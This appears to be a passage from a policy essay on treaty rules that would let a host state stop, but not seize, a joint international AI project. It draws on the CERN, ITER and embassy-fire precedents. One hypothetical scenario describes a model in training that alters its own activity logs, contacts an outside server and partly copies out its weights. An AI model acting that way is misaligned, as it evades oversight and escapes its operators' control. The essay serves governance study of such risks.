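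Hold points would suit the slow scenario well, because they put the decision before the irreversible step. An AI project might need approval before it trained a much larger model or gave an existing one control of an important service. But a host could more easily invent a reason to refuse, because there is no agreed measurement that shows an advanced AI model is safe, whereas the French regulator could point to measured defects in steel and concrete. A host's existing rules may also fit a new technology badly. France did not exempt ITER's vacuum vessel from pressure rules written with fission reactors in mind until April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026).

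### One set of safety rules for two hosts

CERN's site straddles the French-Swiss border, and for decades each country applied its own radiation rules to its part. They replaced these with a joint agreement, which CERN submitted to its council in draft (CERN, 2010). CERN writes the safety rules itself, and the two national regulators certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would. All three meet at least twice a year and agree on a programme of visits, with extra visits if there is an incident.

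An AI project with data centres in several countries would need something similar. Without it, one host might require a safety test that another host's secrecy law forbids. Switzerland and France have also agreed in advance who commands, who pays and who is liable when their emergency services work on each other's side of the CERN site, according to the Swiss government's *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN*.

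CERN's agreement is milder than ITER's on shutdowns. Under it, measures for the hosts' security "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". In practice, a request may differ little from an order, because both hosts keep their older right to take precautions for their own security. Disputes go to the president of CERN's council and then to a single arbitrator, and the agreement sets no deadline for either. ITER's treaty allows 30 days to convene a mediation and another 60 to finish it, which would be far too slow for an AI emergency.

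### Letting the firefighters in

Many headquarters agreements let the host presume it has consent to enter if there is a fire. Dikker Hupkes (2009), in *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations*, compared the agreements of organisations based in the Netherlands and found that the basic version of this rule has three conditions: there must be an emergency, it must need prompt protective action, and the host must have been unable to get permission from the head of the organisation. Some agreements leave out the last condition. Agreements for international courts also let the authorities enter if they have reasonable cause to believe an emergency is about to occur.

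The host has wide discretion, because its own officials decide on the spot whether something is an emergency. A runaway AI model might count as one under some of these clauses, but a treaty for an AI project should explicitly list it as one. Governments drafting the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations considered a fire clause for embassies but rejected it because they thought it would limit inviolability too much.

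Keeping the host out during an emergency may make the damage worse. During a 1977 fire at the American embassy in Moscow, the ambassador kept Soviet firefighters out of the communications centre and other sensitive rooms, and officials blamed this for the severity of the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *150 Forced to Flee Blaze at U.S. Embassy in Moscow*.

When the U.S. embassy in Moscow caught fire again in March 1991, staff called the fire brigade at once, and American Marines led the firefighters through the offices (the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Puts U.S. Moscow Embassy Out of Business* (1991)). The firefighters could move freely through the building for about two hours, but the Marines' breathing equipment ran out after about half an hour, and they could no longer stay with them. Some of the firefighters stole computer disks and papers, including classified ones, according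 to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Firefighters Stole U.S. Documents at Embassy*. The White House said that KGB agents had also got in (the Los Angeles Times' *KGB Snooped During Embassy Fire, U.S. Says* (1991)).

The embassy fire was apparently an accident, started by sparks from a welder's torch. A host could therefore exploit a real emergency without having to stage one. The embassy's most sensitive rooms were locked, and nobody broke into them. Partners in an AI project would need inspectors equipped to stay during an emergency, and locks that would hold if the inspectors had to leave anyway.

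### A rule for stopping without taking

A treaty for a joint AI project could combine these precedents as follows. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

1. The host's AI safety regulator may order the project to stop some or all of its machines in the host's territory if it finds a serious and imminent danger. It must give its reasons in writing with the order.
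2. If the project does not obey within an hour, officials may cut the power, using switches outside the computer halls.
3. The host may not remove, copy or run the models, or take any device that stores them.
4. Inspectors from at least two partner countries are on duty day and night and accompany the officials. If the inspectors have to leave, the officials leave too, except to save lives.
5. The order lapses after seven days unless three of the other eight founders vote to confirm it. A confirmation lasts 30 days, and any further one needs five votes. The host may not issue a new order for the same reason without those votes.

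Stopping a model can make it harder to steal, because the readable copy in the chips' memory disappears when the power goes off. The stored copy remains, but the host could not unlock it alone if the founders had split its key as MacAskill suggests.

The rule would also make intervention unattractive to a host that only wanted the project for itself. In the report's formula, a host that can stop the project but not use it has a q of zero. With s at 0.52, such a host would gain from a permanent stop only if it valued denying the technology to others at more than 52% of the project's value. A host with a strong AI programme of its own might value denial that highly, which is one reason for the time limit.

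Investigators would often have to run a suspect model to find out whether it was dangerous. The founders could appoint a joint team to do this on a few isolated machines, with the host's experts watching. The host would learn something about the model but would not have a copy.

The time limit is the most debatable part. Suppose the founders cannot agree, and there is a 5% chance that the host is right. Restarting would then be worse on average than staying off if an accident would do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless stop. An accident with a model that might escape control could easily do more harm than that. The rule therefore requires only three votes the first time. A real danger should persuade three of the eight governments, while a host acting alone could not lawfully keep the project closed. A lower threshold would be safer against a dangerous model, but a powerful host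 would then need to bully fewer partners to keep the project closed.

If the project had computers in several countries, the host's order could also stop the same model at every site for the first 24 hours. Otherwise, a dangerous model might keep running in Canada after the United States had switched it off. After the 24 hours, each partner would decide what to do at its own sites.

### One honest use and one pretext

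Suppose an engineer notices at 2 a.m. that a model in training has altered its own activity logs and connected to an outside server. The director is on a plane, and her deputy suspects a software fault and wants to wait until morning, so the engineer calls the regulator on an emergency line. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff, as well as leaders, be able to trigger an emergency pause.

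The regulator issues a written order at three. The deputy still hesitates, so at four two officials and two partner inspectors walk to the switchyard and cut the power. The partners stop their own sites within the same hour. On the third day a joint team reports that the model had indeed been trying to copy itself out and had sent only a small part of its weights. All eight partners vote to confirm the stop. A month later the project resumes from an earlier version of the model. Under full immunity, the police would have had to wait for the deputy's permission, and a complete copy might have left the site by morning.

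Suppose the host wants to deploy a new model but has just lost the vote because four other founders objected. Two weeks later its regulator announces, citing secret evidence, that the model may have helped terrorists design a biological weapon. Officials arrive with computer specialists, who say they must copy the storage drives before anyone tampers with them. The inspectors refuse and the halls stay locked, so the officials cut the power and leave.

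The partners ask to see the evidence and receive a two-page summary. Only one votes to confirm the order, and it lapses after seven days. The host then says the switchyard needs repairs that will take another month.

The partners no longer have to prove that the biological threat was invented, only that the seven days are over and the power is still off. That could trigger penalties agreed in advance, such as the expiry of the host's licences to import chips. Without the time limit, the argument about secret evidence might have gone on for months, as Anthropic and the Pentagon are still arguing about whether the company is a security risk.

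The host would still have leverage over the partners, who could not turn the power back on themselves. It could offer to finish the repairs early if they changed their votes on deployment. A bolder host might push the inspectors aside and take the drives. It would then have an encrypted copy of the weights and plenty of time to try to decrypt it, but it would have broken the treaty in front of witnesses. The rule would not protect against a host that had secretly copied the weights while the project was running normally.

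### Would it be better to put a government in charge?

Some people would rather give a capable government full control than only the power to stop the machines. A single government can act within hours, and it is responsible for the safety of people who live near the site. If it also took over competing projects, fewer developers could make a reckless mistake. Its security agencies could help guard the model against foreign spies. Supporters of full control would probably find the seven-day limit absurd, because a committee's failure to agree could be enough to restart a dangerous machine. They might accept a joint body, but they would keep the machines off until it voted to restart them.

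Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a project under direct American control could restrain itself, without saying whether such a project would be a good idea. A board of technical experts, given legal powers by Congress, would have to approve important steps such as training a new model. The project would also plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power. This could work well under a government that wanted to be restrained, but Congress could take away the board's powers, and foreign partners would have no vote on that decision.

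Others fear government control more than almost anything else about AI. Barnett and Scher rate a national project run by the United States as high-risk both for losing control of the AI and for locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime. They think such a project would race against other countries, leaving it little time to be careful. They prefer an international ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, which they rate as low-risk for losing control and medium-risk for lock-in.

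People with this fear might object even to a limited right of entry, since a host that has visited a site for years knows where everything is. They can also point out that governments stretch words like "security". Dikker Hupkes calls national security clauses an anomaly that can seriously threaten an organisation's immunities, and notes that none of the Dutch headquarters agreements has one. The proposed rule is narrower than those clauses because it requires written reasons, an imminent danger and the partners' votes. But these limits would protect the partners only while the host still respected the treaty at least in part.

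The disagreement is largely about whether an uncontrollable model or a government that can't be removed is likelier to come first. Someone who expects the model first should want longer stops that need fewer votes to confirm, while someone who expects the government first should want shorter stops that need more votes. Neither needs to give the host a copy of the weights, because a government that only wants to prevent an accident can switch the machines off. The partners should therefore be suspicious of a host that insists on more than the power to do that before it signs.
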